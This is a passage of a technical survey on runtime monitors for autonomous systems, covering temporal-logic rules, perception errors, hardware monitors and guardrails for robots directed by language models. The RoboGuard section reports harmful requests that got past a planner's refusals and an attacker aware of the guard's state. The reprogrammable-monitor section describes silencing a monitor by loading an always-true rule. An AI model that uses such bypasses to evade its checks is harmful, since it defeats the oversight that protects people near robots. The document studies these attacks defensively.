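In the same paper, Hoxha and colleagues test a simpler monitor that predicts only the seven present values, stores them and applies the rule to the stored history. This monitor can also handle nested rules. They compare the two monitors on the crossroad and on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded traffic scenes. The rule in the table requires the space in front to have stayed clear, and the failure level is 10% at a randomly chosen moment.

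| Test and look-back | Error bound, timed parts | Error bound, present values | Steps cleared, timed parts | Steps cleared, present values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, 1 step | 0.33 | 0.21 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Crossroad, 4 steps | 0.39 | 0.38 | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Crossroad, 16 steps | 0.56 | 2.25 | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Waymo, 1 step | 0.81 | 0.91 | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Waymo, 16 steps | 1.91 | 2.94 | 85.5% | 74.4% |

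With a look-back of 16 steps, the simpler monitor combines 17 estimates, and its bound must cover the worst error among them. But the robustness of "historically clear" depends only on the lowest clearance in the period, and the worst error may occur at another step. A network that predicts the lowest clearance directly doesn't have to cover those other errors, although the prediction is harder to learn. As a result, the simpler monitor's bound is four times as wide as the direct network's on the crossroad, but only about one and a half times as wide on the Waymo data.

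The space in front was clear at nearly every step of these tests, so nearly every step that a monitor failed to clear was a false alarm. Requiring a guarantee for the whole run causes many more false alarms. On the crossroad, both monitors then clear only about 36% of steps with the 16-step rule. On the Waymo data, the simpler monitor clears 66% and the one with timed parts clears 41%, which reverses their order.

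The monitors missed some violations of rules that the traffic sometimes broke. Traffic broke one Waymo rule at about 4% of steps. The monitor with timed parts wrongly cleared 32% of those steps, and the simpler monitor wrongly cleared 10%. Both results are compatible with a failure level of 10% because that level applies to all steps, not only the dangerous ones.

The Waymo test uses real traffic, but Hoxha and colleagues drew the bird's-eye views from the recorded data instead of using real camera images. Neither monitor forecasts, so any lead time has to come from the margins in the rule.

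### Defining a condition by example

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the object", are hard to express as a distance. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) defines them through reference images, which the engineer chooses to show the condition. An encoder, a neural network already trained on many images, converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes usually get similar embeddings. The predicate holds if the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most ε, and the robustness is ε minus that distance.

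Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025) proposed embedding temporal logic (ETL) in *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* and tried it on robot planning. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it into a monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. In one example, the references show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the distance threshold ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance from the references rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last value exceeds ε, so the rule "always not grasped" fails at the fourth frame, when the gripper has taken hold of the object. ETL's operators have no time intervals, so the logic can express the order of events but not a deadline in seconds.

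The threshold ε comes from labelled recordings. One method picks the ε with the highest F1 score. The other finds the frame in each recording that looks least like the references even though the condition holds. It then uses conformal prediction to choose an ε that covers such frames in, for example, 90% of new runs. This limits the chance of missing the condition, which is the right error to limit when the condition is a danger. When the condition is a goal, a larger ε makes false reports of success more likely. In a test with a simulated car, the conformal threshold raised the share of goal frames detected from 83% to 93% and lowered the share of danger frames detected from 94% to 92%.

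| Test | F1, ETL | F1, best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car near an obstacle | 0.80 | – |
| Simulated arm, stacking blocks | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Simulated arm, sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Simulated arm, picking and placing | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Recordings of real arms, five tasks | 0.81 | 0.39 |

For the simulated arms, the alternatives were two methods that measure how much an image differs from images from successful runs. For the real arms, the alternative was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, so the large difference is weak evidence about current models.

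A further test on 15 real recordings used the sequence "hold, then release". The "release" predicate was true in every frame after a release, but only 16% of the frames it flagged were correct, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. Its accuracy over all frames was also only 16%, so it was true in practically every frame. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor still got the order right in all recordings. This is weak evidence, since a predicate that is always true will also be true after any hold. The correct labels came from the measured opening of the gripper, so an ordinary STL rule on that signal would have worked without a camera.

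A threshold of 0.409 also has no physical unit, so an engineer cannot derive it from a stopping distance, compare it with the accuracy of a sensor or calculate how soon the robot will reach it. The engineer must choose new thresholds for each new encoder. Robustness still measures how much the embedding could change before the verdict changes, but a change in lighting might move the embedding further than a dangerous movement of the arm would.

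The encoder may also discard information the monitor needs. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how an encoder can give the same embedding to a safe state and an unsafe one. No threshold can then separate them, just as checking the words "switch the heater on" can't tell you whether the tank is cool or hot.

### Learning a substitute rule in simulation

A third approach keeps the true rule in physical units but uses it only to label training data. Nesterini and colleagues, whose car-following test appeared in the section on cruise control, work in four steps:

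1. Simulate 2,000 drives and record both the true state and the signals available to the car.
2. Label each drive as safe or unsafe according to the true rule, for example that the distance to the car in front always stays between 5 and 15 metres.
3. Remove the true state and the last 100 time steps. This leaves signals such as the number of black pixels in the image.
4. Search for an STL rule on these signals that predicts the labels.

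The search starts with a random formula. It repeatedly replaces part of the formula, fits the numbers in it and keeps the new version if its cost is lower. Early on, it also accepts some worse versions, to avoid settling too soon. The cost is the sum of one term for false alarms and one for misses, each of which is

share of drives misjudged + ½ × average size of their robustness + 2 if the share exceeds 70%.

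The middle part penalises errors made by a wide margin. The last part prevents a trivial solution, such as a rule that calls every drive safe. Only 15% of the car-following drives were unsafe, so that rule is right 85% of the time, but its miss rate of 100% gives it a loss of at least 3. Two of the three earlier methods in the comparison produced a monitor that calls every drive safe, and the third caught 2 of the 69 violations.

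The final monitor adds up the robustness of ten learned rules and raises an alarm if the total is not positive. In the second test, a car must change lanes to avoid traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle.

| | Following a car | Avoiding cones |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drives in the data | 15% | 5% |
| Violations caught | 77% | 96% |
| Alarms that were correct | 95% | 81% |
| Time to learn ten rules | 16 hours | 1.3 hours |

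Rules of this kind are short enough to read. One from the car-following test requires that, from step 321 on, the number of black pixels eventually stays below 38. This makes sense because dark boxes beside the road confused the car's vision system and drew the car towards them. A simplified rule from the cone test requires that the second-largest object the vision system detects is always eventually at least a certain size. If that object is too small, the car has probably not recognised all the cones.

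On a finite record, "eventually always" and "always eventually" both take the value of the last reading, so each of these two rules amounts to a threshold on the latest image. The tests also evaluated each drive once, 100 steps before its end, a point that can't be identified while the car is still moving. A monitor in service would have to decide at every step, with many more chances for a false alarm. Every drive in the training data had cones. On an empty road, the cone rule by itself would raise an alarm because there would be no second object to detect.

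When Nesterini and colleagues removed 150 steps instead of 100, F1 scores were similar in both tests, so a longer warning was feasible. When they removed 50 steps, the cone monitor made no errors, but they suspect that this leaves too little time to avoid the crash.

### When the controller and the monitor are wrong together

Perception errors alone can make a sound controller dangerous. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes three driving controllers that were safe in all 54 simulated scenarios when they received the true state. With a learned perception system, the same controllers crashed or left their lane in 45 of those scenarios. If a monitor uses the same wrong distance as the controller, the robustness it computes stays positive until the collision. In the cruise-control tests where emergency braking shared OpenPilot's false data, it usually failed for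 the same reason.

Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies on cameras alone, is under investigation in the United States. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility degrades the cameras' performance. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed additional crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*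 (2026) which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise.

A second neural network on the same camera helps less than its error rate suggests. If two networks each misjudge a share p of images and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong on a share

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If the controller's and the monitor's networks each misjudge 1% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found error correlations close to 0.6 on simple image-recognition tasks, even between networks with different designs and training data. At that correlation, both networks are wrong on 0.6% of images, so the monitor's network errs on 60% of the images that the controller's network misjudges, which are the ones where the monitor is needed. Adding more networks does not necessarily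 solve this. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 vision-language models and finds their errors so similar that together they are worth fewer than three independent ones.

This limits the guarantee of Hoxha and colleagues. A bound that holds in 90% of runs can still fail in most of the runs where the controller misjudges a pedestrian. An engineer could cover those runs by calibrating only on images that the controller's perception gets wrong, if there are enough of them.

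If an ETL monitor shares its encoder with the planner, neither can detect a hazard that the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares several safety filter designs, and the one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions. That result concerns false alarms rather than missed hazards. A separate encoder can also retain information that the planner's encoder loses, but it cannot recover what the camera never captured.

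The cone monitor of Nesterini and colleagues uses the output of the same network that steers the car around the cones, yet it catches most of that network's failures. This is possible because the labels came from the true distance, so the search could identify output patterns that occur when the network fails to detect something. The method works only if the failure changes the signals and occurred in the simulations. For example, a pedestrian hidden by glare may produce the same signals as an empty road.

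Other monitors check the perception system itself, for example by looking for images unlike those in its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests on vision-based aircraft landing, a combination of such monitors rejected about half of the sources of error but raised many false alarms.

A different type of sensor gives more independence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a vehicle whose safety layer monitors a learned obstacle detector and brakes if it misses a critical obstacle. The safety layer has its own detector, which finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar (laser distance) measurements. Assuming the lidar works correctly, the designers can calculate which obstacles the lidar detector is certain to find, and from that the highest speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time. *Exteroceptive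 Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that can defeat even a combination of camera, lidar and radar, such as software that delivers frozen or late data, or a calibration error that shifts the positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy.

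## Monitors built into a separate chip

The monitors described so far have been programs. A program that shares a computer with the controller can stop when the controller's software crashes, and it can fall behind when other tasks occupy the processor. A monitor on its own chip keeps running whatever the controller's software does. It evaluates every part of the rule in parallel at each clock tick, so its response time is a fixed number of ticks, which an engineer can calculate in advance. The separate chip does not protect against errors in a sensor that it shares with the controller.

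Engineers usually try out such monitors on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic they can rewire after manufacture. It consists mainly of lookup tables, which store the results of small logical functions, and flip-flops, which store one bit each. *Real-Time Monitoring for Correctness and Robustness* (Jakšić, 2018) describes how to turn an STL rule into an FPGA circuit. The circuits were meant for laboratories where engineers test new chips at full speed, often by watching signals on an oscilloscope.

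### From a rule to a circuit

An analogue-to-digital converter measures the signal, and a comparator checks each reading against the threshold in the rule. The converter on the chip that Jakšić used takes up to a million readings per second. After the comparator, the circuit handles only true and false, so it outputs whether the signal satisfies the rule but gives no robustness value.

A circuit cannot read future inputs, so the method converts the rule into a past-time one by shifting every time reference back by the rule's horizon. RTAMT does the same in software. "If A then B within 3 seconds" becomes "if A was true exactly 3 seconds ago, then B has been true at some time since".

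The converted rule needs a small memory. With one reading per second, three registers shift the value of A along by one place each second. A counter records the seconds since B was last true, up to 4. The circuit signals a violation when the last register holds a 1 and the counter is above 3.

| t (s) | A | B | A 1, 2 and 3 s ago | Seconds since B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 | met |
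| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 | met |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 | met |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 2 | met |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 | met |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 0 | 4 | met |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 | 4 | met |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 0 1 | 4 | violated |

The first A occurs at t = 1 and B follows one second later, but the circuit gives its verdict on that A only at t = 4. No B follows the second A, which occurs at t = 5, and the alarm sounds at t = 8. Each verdict comes three seconds after the moment it concerns, so the conversion gives no early warning.

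At a million readings per second, the same three-second delay would take three million registers, 28 times the number of flip-flops on the chip. Jakšić's alternative stores only the changes in A. Each change starts a counter, and when the counter reaches three seconds, the circuit repeats the change at its output. Counting to three million takes 22 bits, so if A changes at most four times in any three seconds, 88 bits are enough. But if a noisy sensor makes A flicker more often than the engineer assumed, the circuit can run out of counters.

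The circuit's size depends heavily on the rule. The table shows four circuits for rules of the form "p is true exactly when the condition holds". The chip has 106,400 flip-flops and 53,200 lookup tables.

| Condition | Flip-flops | Lookup tables | Highest clock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| q since r, with r in the last 5,000 steps | 20 | 36 | 346 MHz |
| q since r, with r 4,500 to 5,000 steps ago | 309 | 1,446 | 213 MHz |
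| q until r, within 200 steps, with registers | 22,006 | 3,476 | 177 MHz |
| q until r, within 200 steps, with counters | 3,500 | 7,630 | 103 MHz |

The first rule looks back 5,000 steps but needs almost no hardware, because one counter covers the whole period. The "until" rule looks only 200 steps ahead but takes a fifth of the chip's flip-flops when built with registers, because after the conversion its circuit has to separately track each stretch in which q held. Even the slowest of these circuits could process a hundred times as many readings as the converter supplies, so the converter limits how fast physical signals can be monitored.

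### Laboratory tests

In one of Jakšić's tests, a trigger started a fading 5 kHz wave. Within 1 millisecond, the voltage had to drop to 0.5 volts or less and then stay there for 0.5 milliseconds. The monitor took 200,000 readings per second, so the horizon was 300 readings and each verdict came 1.5 milliseconds late. The monitor correctly reported that the wave was settling too slowly.

Jakšić also tested the monitors on the Serial Peripheral Interface, a common link between chips. They caught injected errors such as a clock pulse that arrived slightly before the receiving device had been selected. The rules they checked refer only to the past, so no conversion delayed the verdicts. The monitors ran at 100 MHz, the system's clock rate.

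The thesis also contains a large industrial study of SENT (Single Edge Nibble Transmission), a protocol that car sensors use to send readings to a control unit. SENT encodes every four bits as the time between two falling edges of a voltage, so a timing error can change the reading. Jakšić expressed the protocol's requirements in STL and built FPGA monitors for them. These monitors log each violation, recover and continue, so that a faulty message does not end the monitoring of a long data stream. Jakšić also measured the robustness of SENT signals with a method that accounts for deviations in both value and timing.

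In *Applying High-Level Synthesis for Synthesizing Hardware Runtime STL Monitors of Mission-Critical Properties*, Selyunin, Nguyen and colleagues used a Zedboard, a low-cost development board with an FPGA. They wrote each temporal operator in C++ and used a design tool to translate it into a circuit. Their example is a missile launched from a ship. After the launch signal, the firing signal must follow within four time steps, and no detonation signal may come in the five steps after firing. In simulation, the monitor caught a detonation that came too early and a firing that came too late. The team then ran the monitor on the board, with and without injected faults.

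The horizon of this rule is nine steps. Suppose the launch signal comes at step 0, the firing signal at step 1 and the detonation signal at step 3. The converted rule reports the violation at step 9, six steps after the explosion. An engineer can avoid this delay by writing the rule to start from the dangerous command, as in "if the detonation signal arrives, there has been no firing in the last five steps". The same sequences of firing and detonation violate this version, but it refers only to the past, so a circuit can check it as soon as the detonation signal arrives and block the signal before it reaches the missile.

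### Verdicts before the horizon

Where a rule can't be rewritten this way, a monitor can still give its verdict as soon as the outcome is certain. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026) implements such monitors, called observers, in Lustre, a language for control software that recalculates all its values at every clock tick. The aviation industry uses a commercial version called SCADE. The observers output true, false or unknown. In one simulation, a car follows another that brakes to a stop. The rule required that, for each tick from 2 to 6, the gap be safe at some point one to four ticks later. The observer confirmed this at tick 7, whereas a converted rule would have taken until tick 10.

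For nested rules, the observer contains a copy of the inner rule for each possible starting tick. The eight tested rules needed between 3 and 65 copies. Checking each rule took 7 to 207 nanoseconds per tick on a laptop, which is negligible for a controller that acts every millisecond.

The observer gives no early verdicts when a rule has to hold forever, because it starts a new copy at every tick but reads each copy's result only at the end of that copy's horizon. In another test, the gap had to keep returning, within a set time, to at least 10 metres for two ticks in a row. It fell below 10 metres at tick 11 and stayed there. By tick 13 it could no longer recover in time, but the alarm came at tick 14, half a second later.

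The compiler builds the observer into the same program as the controller, so a crash can stop both, but engineers can analyse exactly the code that will run. Kenwright and colleagues checked their observers with Kind 2, a program that tries to prove that a rule holds for every possible behaviour of a system, and its results agreed with the observers' verdicts.

### Settling at a level not known in advance

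Jakšić's settling rule sets the voltage limit at 0.5 volts. Other rules require only that a signal settles, at whatever level. Chalupa and colleagues express this in Signal First-Order Logic, the richer logic they use for rules that STL cannot express. In one example, there must be some level r such that, at most 10 time units after a trigger, the signal begins an 8-unit period within 0.5 of r. The logic can also express comparisons between durations, such as a requirement that one signal's rise time be within 10% of another's.

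The robustness of the settling rule is 0.5 minus half the difference between the highest and lowest values in the calmest 8-unit stretch that starts in time. In one trace these values were 3.0 and 1.75, so the robustness was 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. The conversion to the past works as before, with a delay of 10 + 8 = 18 units.

The monitor needs to keep only the data within the horizon, which suits a device with little memory. But it finds the best r by calculating with polyhedra (regions bounded by linear inequalities), which takes much more computation than comparators and counters do. For this rule, a circuit could avoid the polyhedra by tracking the highest and lowest readings in a sliding window.

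### Rules that can change in service

To change the rule in an FPGA monitor, engineers generally have to generate a new circuit and rewrite thousands of lookup tables or more. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor whose circuit stays the same when the rule changes. Its rules are written in metric temporal logic, which works on true-or-false values, so comparators must first convert any physical signals. A short program sets each unit's logical operation and the path its results take through the circuit. The results wait in queues whose cells hold "true", "false" or "maybe". A cell may change from "maybe" to its final value early, but the circuit outputs that value only when the cell reaches a fixed place in the queue, so the verdict comes after a fixed delay.

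The largest version accepts 16 input conditions, 16 operators and time limits of up to 256 steps. It would take up 0.55 mm², about 0.14% of a typical processor chip, and deliver 1.25 billion verdicts per second. These figures come from design software, not from a finished chip. In a simulation of a smaller version, loading a new rule took 41 clock ticks, or 33 nanoseconds at 1.25 GHz. The verdicts on the two test rules came 8 and 11 ticks late. One and three of those ticks were spent waiting for the future steps the rules depended on, and the rest were spent passing data through the circuit.

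This speed is meant for checking every instruction a processor executes. At the full clock rate, 256 steps last only 0.2 microseconds. To cover the heater's three-second deadline with 256 steps, the monitor would have to take readings about 12 milliseconds apart.

Hebballi and colleagues place the monitor on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because the connection between an FPGA and a processor is too slow to carry data on every instruction. Sharing the silicon weakens the case that the monitor is independent, since an electrical fault could disable both. The case is weaker still if the controller's software can write to the monitor's programming pins. A software fault or an attacker could then load a rule that is always true, and the monitor would keep running but never raise an alarm. To prevent this, an engineer could connect the pins only to a separate device that accepts no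 input from the controller.

Changing the rule also interrupts the monitoring. A gap of 33 nanoseconds is harmless for a heater, but the new monitor does not check deadlines that were already running under the old rule. If the flow drops one second before the change, nothing checks whether the power falls in the remaining two seconds. To prevent this, the old monitor would have to run alongside the new one until the last of the old deadlines has passed.

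### Between two readings

Fainekos and Pappas's main condition for trusting a verdict between samples depends on robustness. A yes-or-no circuit does not calculate robustness, so the engineer has to build a margin into the threshold. In Jakšić's settling test, the wave initially swung between 0.25 and 0.8 volts. At 5 kHz, it can change by about 0.043 volts in the 5 microseconds between readings. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.457 volts therefore accounts for any change between readings, but it causes false alarms for signals that settle between those two values.

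A rule that combines several signals can fail between readings even when each signal moves smoothly. Suppose two drones must stay at least half a metre apart and report their positions 20 times a second. Each flies straight at the other at 12 metres per second. At one reading they are 0.6 metres apart. By the next, their recorded paths have crossed and they are again 0.6 metres apart. Both readings satisfy the rule, although the drones have collided.

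Momtaz, Abbas and Bonakdarpour (2023), in *Monitoring Signal Temporal Logic in Distributed Cyber-physical Systems*, detect such cases by connecting the readings with straight lines and checking the rule along the lines as well. This works as long as the real signals stay close to the lines, so it would miss a brief spike between two readings.

### Clocks that disagree

The drones' positions come from two computers, each with its own clock. Software can keep these clocks within a known bound of each other but can't synchronize them perfectly. A monitor that treats the time stamps as exact may therefore combine readings taken at different moments.

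Momtaz and colleagues use the example of water tanks that supply emergency cooling to a nuclear reactor. The tanks' pressures must total at least 600 psi. Suppose two tanks are normally at 400 psi and each briefly drops to 250. According to the time stamps, the second drop starts 0.1 seconds after the first ends, so the total never falls below 650. But if the clocks can differ by 0.2 seconds, the drops may have overlapped, and the total may have fallen to 500.

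The monitor checks whether any possible timing breaks the rule. It may stretch or compress each record, as long as the events within the record stay in order and no moment shifts by more than the clock bound. Because there are infinitely many such timings, the monitor writes the requirements as logical and arithmetic constraints, and a general-purpose solver, Z3, either finds a timing that breaks the rule or shows that none exists. To limit the work, the monitor processes the data in segments and carries over the unfinished part of the rule. For example, if a condition must hold for 5 seconds and has held for the first 3, it must hold for 2 more in the next segment.

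This search finds every violation if the clock bound is correct and the lines between readings are accurate, but it also reports violations that never happened. Momtaz and colleagues counted both in one hour of simulated tank data and half an hour of simulated drone flight.

| Clock bound (s) | Tanks: real violations | Tanks: reported | Drones: real violations | Drones: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
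| 0.05 | 9 | 25 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 42 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 86 | 2 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 160 | 6 | 84 |

The monitor caught every real violation. For the tanks, 16 of its 25 reports were false when the clocks agreed to within 0.05 seconds, and 153 of 160 were false when the bound was 0.5 seconds.

On a large server, the search took about half a second for each one-second segment of data from four tanks, which is fast enough for live use. It took longer with longer segments or more tanks. A small embedded chip could hardly run such a search, so its designers would do better to avoid the need for it by connecting all the sensors to one chip with one clock. If the tanks are too far apart for that, a circuit can add the latest pressure of one tank to the lowest pressure of the other within the clock bound. For two tanks and a rule this simple, that covers every timing the solver would check,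 and it needs only a sliding minimum. The verdict is delayed by the length of the clock bound, because the circuit has to wait for readings that may belong to the same moment.

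## Robots directed by language models: checking plans and checking motion

The monitors described so far apply rules that engineers wrote for one machine with a fixed job, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary English can be asked to do many different jobs. A language model turns each request into a plan, usually a list of skills such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the pot", and conventional software turns each skill into motor commands. Some newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that converts camera images and the instruction directly into movements.

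Suppose such a robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to a table. A monitor can check it at three places:

- the plan, for example to reject a route through a room where a child is playing;
- each action, for example to block "leave the kitchen" while the stove is on;
- the continuous trajectory, for example to raise an alarm if the pot moves faster than 0.5 metres per second within a metre of a person.

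*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, describes temporal-logic rules for plans, as well as simple filters that check each action just before the robot carries it out. It also describes filters that calculate which states an action could lead to and reject the action if any of them are unsafe. These come closer to checking the physical motion, but they check whether the robot stays within a set of safe states, not whether it follows a timed rule.

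### Rules about plans and actions

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design, a program called a "safety chip" that checks each action against rules in LTL, a predecessor of STL that has no durations. An expert writes a rule in English, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". GPT-4 translates it into LTL, and the expert checks the formula. The program combines the formulas into an automaton, a set of states that records which parts of the rules still have to be met. If the next action would break a rule, the program blocks it and tells the language model why, and the model then chooses another action.

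In simulated household tasks with one to five rules, GPT-4 obeyed all the rules in only 56% of runs when they were included in its instructions. With the safety chip and verified formulas, it obeyed them in every run and completed 98% of the tasks. The safety rate was also 100% on a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, but Yang and colleagues assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures in that test. Current models follow instructions much better than GPT-4, so the 56% figure is of historical interest.

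*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against formulas written by a second language model. The robot's designer supplies three rules in plain English: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The second model receives these rules, a list of the robot's skills and a map of the places and objects the robot has found. It never receives the user's request, which protects it from manipulation. It reasons step by step about what each rule means in the current scene, then writes LTL formulas about specific actions, such as "never go to region 2".

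A conventional algorithm then runs the planned actions through an automaton built from the formulas. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot may carry it out. If not, the algorithm returns the safety specification instead. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the result always satisfies the formulas. The proof does not cover whether the formulas express what the designer meant.

RoboGuard was tested on requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, in 210 simulated cases per test. With requests designed to get past the planner's own refusals, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3%. That share rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard let all the safe tasks through. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests.

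The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. In some cases, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon. When it wrote formulas without reasoning first, the share of unsafe plans in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one real-world test, the request was to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about them and let the robot explore. Once the map included a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule and blocked the approach. Whether such a rule comes in time to prevent a collision depends on the robot's speed and its distance from the person, which the formulas don't include. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that LTL may be unsuitable when the robot's dynamics are critical to safety.

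For some hazards, it is enough to check a robot's actions without checking its motion. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for robots. One monitor blocks any transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas no matter how gently the robot pours.

### A shield for a four-legged robot

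*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) checks and corrects the actions of a simulated four-legged robot 50 times a second. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates commands such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into a string of 17 bits. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings.

| Action | Bits | Surroundings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | Terrain (flat, rocky, slippery, soft) | 2 |
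| Feet on the ground next | 4 | Slope | 5 |
| Gait (walk, trot, pace, gallop) | 2 | Distance to obstacle | 4 |
| Speed level, 0 to 15 | 4 | Wind | 4 |
| Turn | 1 | Battery level | 4 |
| Crouch | 1 | External disturbance | 1 |
| Jump | 1 | | |

The rules use a version of LTL that can compare and add the numbers in these fields. On slippery ground, the speed level must not exceed 3. The robot must not gallop on a slope above 8 or jump with a battery level below 2. After its speed exceeds 10, it must eventually slow to 5 or less.

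A program builds the shield in advance by treating the rules as a game between two players. One player chooses the surroundings, within limits such as a change in slope of at most 2 per step. The other chooses the robot's actions and wins by keeping the rules whatever the first player does. If the program finds a winning strategy, it stores it as a table whose internal states record the relevant history. At each step, the shield looks up the surroundings and the proposed action. It passes the action if the rules can still be kept afterwards and otherwise replaces it. For example, it replaces a proposed speed of 5 on slippery ground. The feasible sets of Yu and colleagues use a similar idea but require a physical model of the machine, while the shield uses only limits on how the readings may change.

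The tests covered four simulated robots, with 120 runs of 20 seconds each. In some tests, a second copy of the language model acted as the planner and gave the commands.

| Source of the commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that received explanations of the corrections | 356 | 0 |

The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, out of 20 milliseconds available. Rodríguez and Sánchez also report an average of 3.58 milliseconds for the language model's translation. They do not explain this figure, which is very low for a large model that normally runs on remote servers. The shield would still work if translation were slower, because it can check the last command against new readings at every step. During a one-second translation, it would check the old command 50 times.

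The shielded robots had no violations because the shield enforces the same rules that define a violation. This confirms that the shield works as intended, but not that the rules keep the robot upright. In another test, with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", each type of unshielded robot had between 17 and 36 instability events. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't give the number for the shielded robots. The shield lowered the average speed level from about 11 to 7, which probably helps stability but slows the robot's work.

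The rule about eventually slowing down has no deadline, so a 20-second run cannot show that the robot violated it. An engineer could instead require the robot to slow down within 100 steps, which is two seconds at 50 steps per second. Like the heater's requested power, the speed in this rule is only a command, so a robot sliding on ice can satisfy the rule while moving much faster than it should.

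### Sampling the model's next steps

The monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a language model to sample several possible continuations of an agent's behaviour, each three steps long. It checks them against LTL rules and estimates the risk as the share of continuations that break a rule. If this share exceeds a threshold, the monitor intervenes before the agent acts.

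In one test environment, a text game about cooking, the agent may take a knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. An ordinary monitor reports an unused knife at the fourth step, while a monitor that looks three steps ahead can warn after the first.

A separate program or language model, called the labeller, first lists which basic statements are true at each step, such as "the agent has taken the knife". The monitor then rewrites each rule so that only the unfinished part remains. For example, "eventually pick up the box and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down" once the agent has picked up the box. Alamdari and colleagues tried three interventions:

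- sample five outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- add the unfinished part of the rule to the model's instructions as a reminder;
- take the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

Each method ran 40 times in three text environments: truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments. For every model in every environment, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents completed about as much of their tasks as before.

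The method depends on correct labels. The six language models tested as labellers were right 98% to 99% of the time in the science environment, but only 77% to 79% in the delivery environment. Even so, small models that only labelled events, with LTL used for the temporal reasoning, found violations more reliably than much larger models that judged the whole record by themselves. Those larger models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

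All the tests took place in text, where an action is a short phrase and the game pauses while the monitor samples. A robot keeps moving during that time. The phrase "carry the pot to the table" also doesn't determine how fast the arm will swing, so to predict a spill, the monitor would have to simulate the motion for every sampled action. It would also have to simulate how people and objects respond, whereas the sampled continuations contain no new observations from the environment. Detecting rare dangers takes many samples. If 10% of continuations lead to a violation, a monitor that draws ten samples will miss it about one time in three.

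### Speed, force and seconds

A logic over discrete actions treats "carry the pot to the table" as one step, whether it takes three seconds or thirty. It can require the robot to turn off the stove before leaving the kitchen, but it cannot require the robot to do so within ten seconds of lifting the pot. It also cannot distinguish a smooth movement from a jerk that spills the soup.

STL predicates can refer to measured speed, force or distance, and STL's time limits are in seconds. For a robot carrying a pot of soup, a rule could be "always, if a person is within one metre, then the pot's speed falls below 0.5 metres per second within 0.4 seconds". The plan and the list of actions are the same whether or not the arm slows the pot in time, so checking them can't show whether the robot followed the rule.

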